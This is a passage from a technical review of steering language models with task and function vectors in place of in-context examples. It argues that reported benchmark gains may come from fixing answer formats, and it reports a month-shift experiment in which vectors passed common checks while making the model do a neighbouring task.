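The MMLU psychology result has the same problem. Neither ELICIT nor I2CL had a vector for psychology questions, so they used vectors from other tasks, which still closed 55% and 72% of the gap. Those vectors could not have carried a representation specific to the psychology task, but vectors from other multiple-choice tasks could easily have carried the instruction to answer with a letter. They might also have carried something more general, such as an instruction to recall facts.

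Retrieved examples improved Llama 3 8B's psychology score by almost 29 points, which is suspiciously large. In Vollmer's evaluation, five examples improved the MMLU scores of three small models by only about two points, and Llama 3.2 3B averaged 54.9% over all 57 subjects without examples. Llama 3 8B is larger but scored 54.2% on high school psychology, probably because its prompt hurt its performance. The instruction to "finish your answer with 'X'" may have contributed, since a model could read it as a request to write something else first.

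Kwon and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so label recognition alone can't raise their scores. On their eight classification datasets, ordinary task vectors recovered 38% of the gap in Llama 3.1 8B and function vectors recovered 17%. Both were much less effective than they are on many short tasks, and some of this improvement could still come from correcting a preference for particular labels.

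Lu and colleagues' MMLU results are also unlikely to come from the model learning to write a valid answer, because their scoring compares the probabilities of the options' full text, so the model always chooses one of them. But this scoring method makes the baseline weak. Context Tuning raised Llama 3.2 3B's score to 43.7%. The same model scored about 11 points higher without tuning in Vollmer's zero-shot test, which used option letters.

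On BBH, Lu and colleagues required the model's answer to match the correct one exactly, so format could matter more there, although their instructions already told the model to answer with only a letter where appropriate. Separating wrong answers from badly formatted ones would show how much of the 17-point gain came from better reasoning.

Prompts can cause similar problems on GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 77–79% in the studies by Wu, Cai and colleagues and by He and colleagues, which used step-by-step prompts without examples. Xiong and colleagues report only 37.9% for Llama 3.1 8B without examples but 80.1% with them. The high score with examples suggests that they used the Instruct version. If so, their plain "Input" and "Output" template probably lowered the score by about 40 points, and the examples and task operator mostly reversed that drop, while the single vectors did not.

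In the same study, the scaling-only operator, which failed completely on translation, raised Qwen3 4B's GSM8K score from 74.5% to 79.8%, about as much as the version that also added the examples' contribution (79.6%). This also supports a partly general explanation, because at least part of the improvement doesn't require adding a representation of how to solve the problems.

On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, both Qwen models started below the 25% expected from guessing. The task operator raised both to 33.3% in the main comparison. Over five random choices of examples, it averaged 29.1% and 29.5%, a few points above chance, while task vectors and function vectors remained below 25%.

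### A separate vector for every question

Adaptive Task Vectors can contain information about the new question, unlike ordinary task vectors, because GPT-2 generates them from that question. GPT-2 is also trained to produce vectors that help the larger model answer correctly, so they could contain information about the answer as well as the task.

GPT-2 probably isn't solving the questions on its own. Larger versions should be able to answer more questions, but using them made almost no difference to the results. GPT-2 could still learn simple cues, such as which wording usually goes with "Yes" or "No".

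Five of the test tasks were not used in training, so the system can't have simply memorised their questions. On these, Adaptive Task Vectors raised Llama 3 8B's average from 39.9% to 63.4%, compared with 56.4% for the prompt with retrieved examples. But like many of the training tasks, four of the five use lettered options and the other uses "Yes" and "No". One is also closely related to a training task, since both ask about social bias, one concerning religion and the other age. The trained system therefore transfers to new questions, but this result doesn't show that it represents a new kind of task.

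Swapping vectors between questions would be a good test of whether they mostly represent the task. If they do, a vector made for one ball-swapping puzzle should work almost as well on another. If accuracy drops sharply, the vector probably contains information specific to its original question. Kang and colleagues instead plotted the vectors for two BBH tasks and found that similar questions had similar vectors, which would happen under either explanation.

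Kwon and colleagues measured how much their method gained from making the vector depend on the question. A fixed vector, the average difference between the final states with and without examples, scored 55.7% on their classification datasets, which was worse than using no vector. Their linear map, which produces a different vector for each question, scored 75.2%. But these vectors act after the last layer, where a fixed vector can only make the same words more or less likely for every question, so the result doesn't apply to vectors added in the middle layers.

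They also propose comparing the model's full set of label probabilities instead of only its accuracy. For labels $c$ and questions $x$, their measure is

$$d = \operatorname{mean}_{x} \sum_c P_{\text{few}}(c \mid x)\,\log \frac{P_{\text{few}}(c \mid x)}{P_{\text{vec}}(c \mid x)}$$

where $P_{\text{few}}$ comes from the few-shot prompt and $P_{\text{vec}}$ from the run with the vector. The measure is zero if the probabilities match. For a question with two labels, if the examples lead to probabilities of 80% and 20% but the vector leads to 20% and 80%, it is 0.83. The fixed vector averaged 0.69 and the linear map 0.15.

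Such a comparison could show that a trained vector raises accuracy by making the model behave quite differently from how it behaves with examples. But a close match doesn't prove that the mechanisms are the same. Kwon and colleagues' map, for example, produces a good match by changing the final state, after every layer that might have used a task representation has run.

### When a vector does a different task

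Even an extracted vector can improve the average score while making the model do the wrong task. A 2026 experiment shows how, using a task in which Llama 3.2 3B had to move a month forward by a fixed number of months. For a shift of three, the examples included "March → June" and "April → July", so the correct answer for February was May.

The experimenters extracted a function vector for each of the 12 possible shifts, first with examples drawn from all 12 months, then with restricted sets, such as only September to December. The number of examples per prompt stayed the same, so prompts from smaller sets repeated months more often.

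The vectors from the restricted sets passed three common checks. The model could do the task from the examples, including for months not in the examples. Vectors extracted from two halves of the prompts were almost identical. Adding even the worst set of vectors to a prompt without examples raised average accuracy from 8% to 26%.

But these vectors usually made the model name a month next to the one in the question, whatever the intended shift. For February and a shift of three, it would tend to answer January or March. This was hard to see from the average accuracy because a neighbouring month is correct, or nearly correct, for shifts of zero, one and eleven. A model that succeeded on only those three of the 12 shifts would have an accuracy of 25%.

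To separate the two tasks, the experimenters looked only at the other nine shifts. They subtracted the share of answers that were neighbouring months from the share that were correct. A score of +1 means the vector always produces the intended shift, and −1 means it always produces a neighbouring month.

| Months in the examples | Average number of different months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the hardest shift | Correct minus neighbouring |
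|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

With the restricted sets, the model did better from examples, but the vectors did worse. The model's ability to do a task from a prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that a vector from the same prompt represents that task. None of the 672 layer and strength settings made a faulty vector favour the intended shift. The vectors probably failed because a few repeated months leave the task poorly specified, and moving to a neighbouring month is a familiar alternative. The experiment covers only one model and one family of tasks, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

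Similarly, a researcher could believe that a vector from one MMLU subject represents that subject when it supplies only the letter format of the answers.
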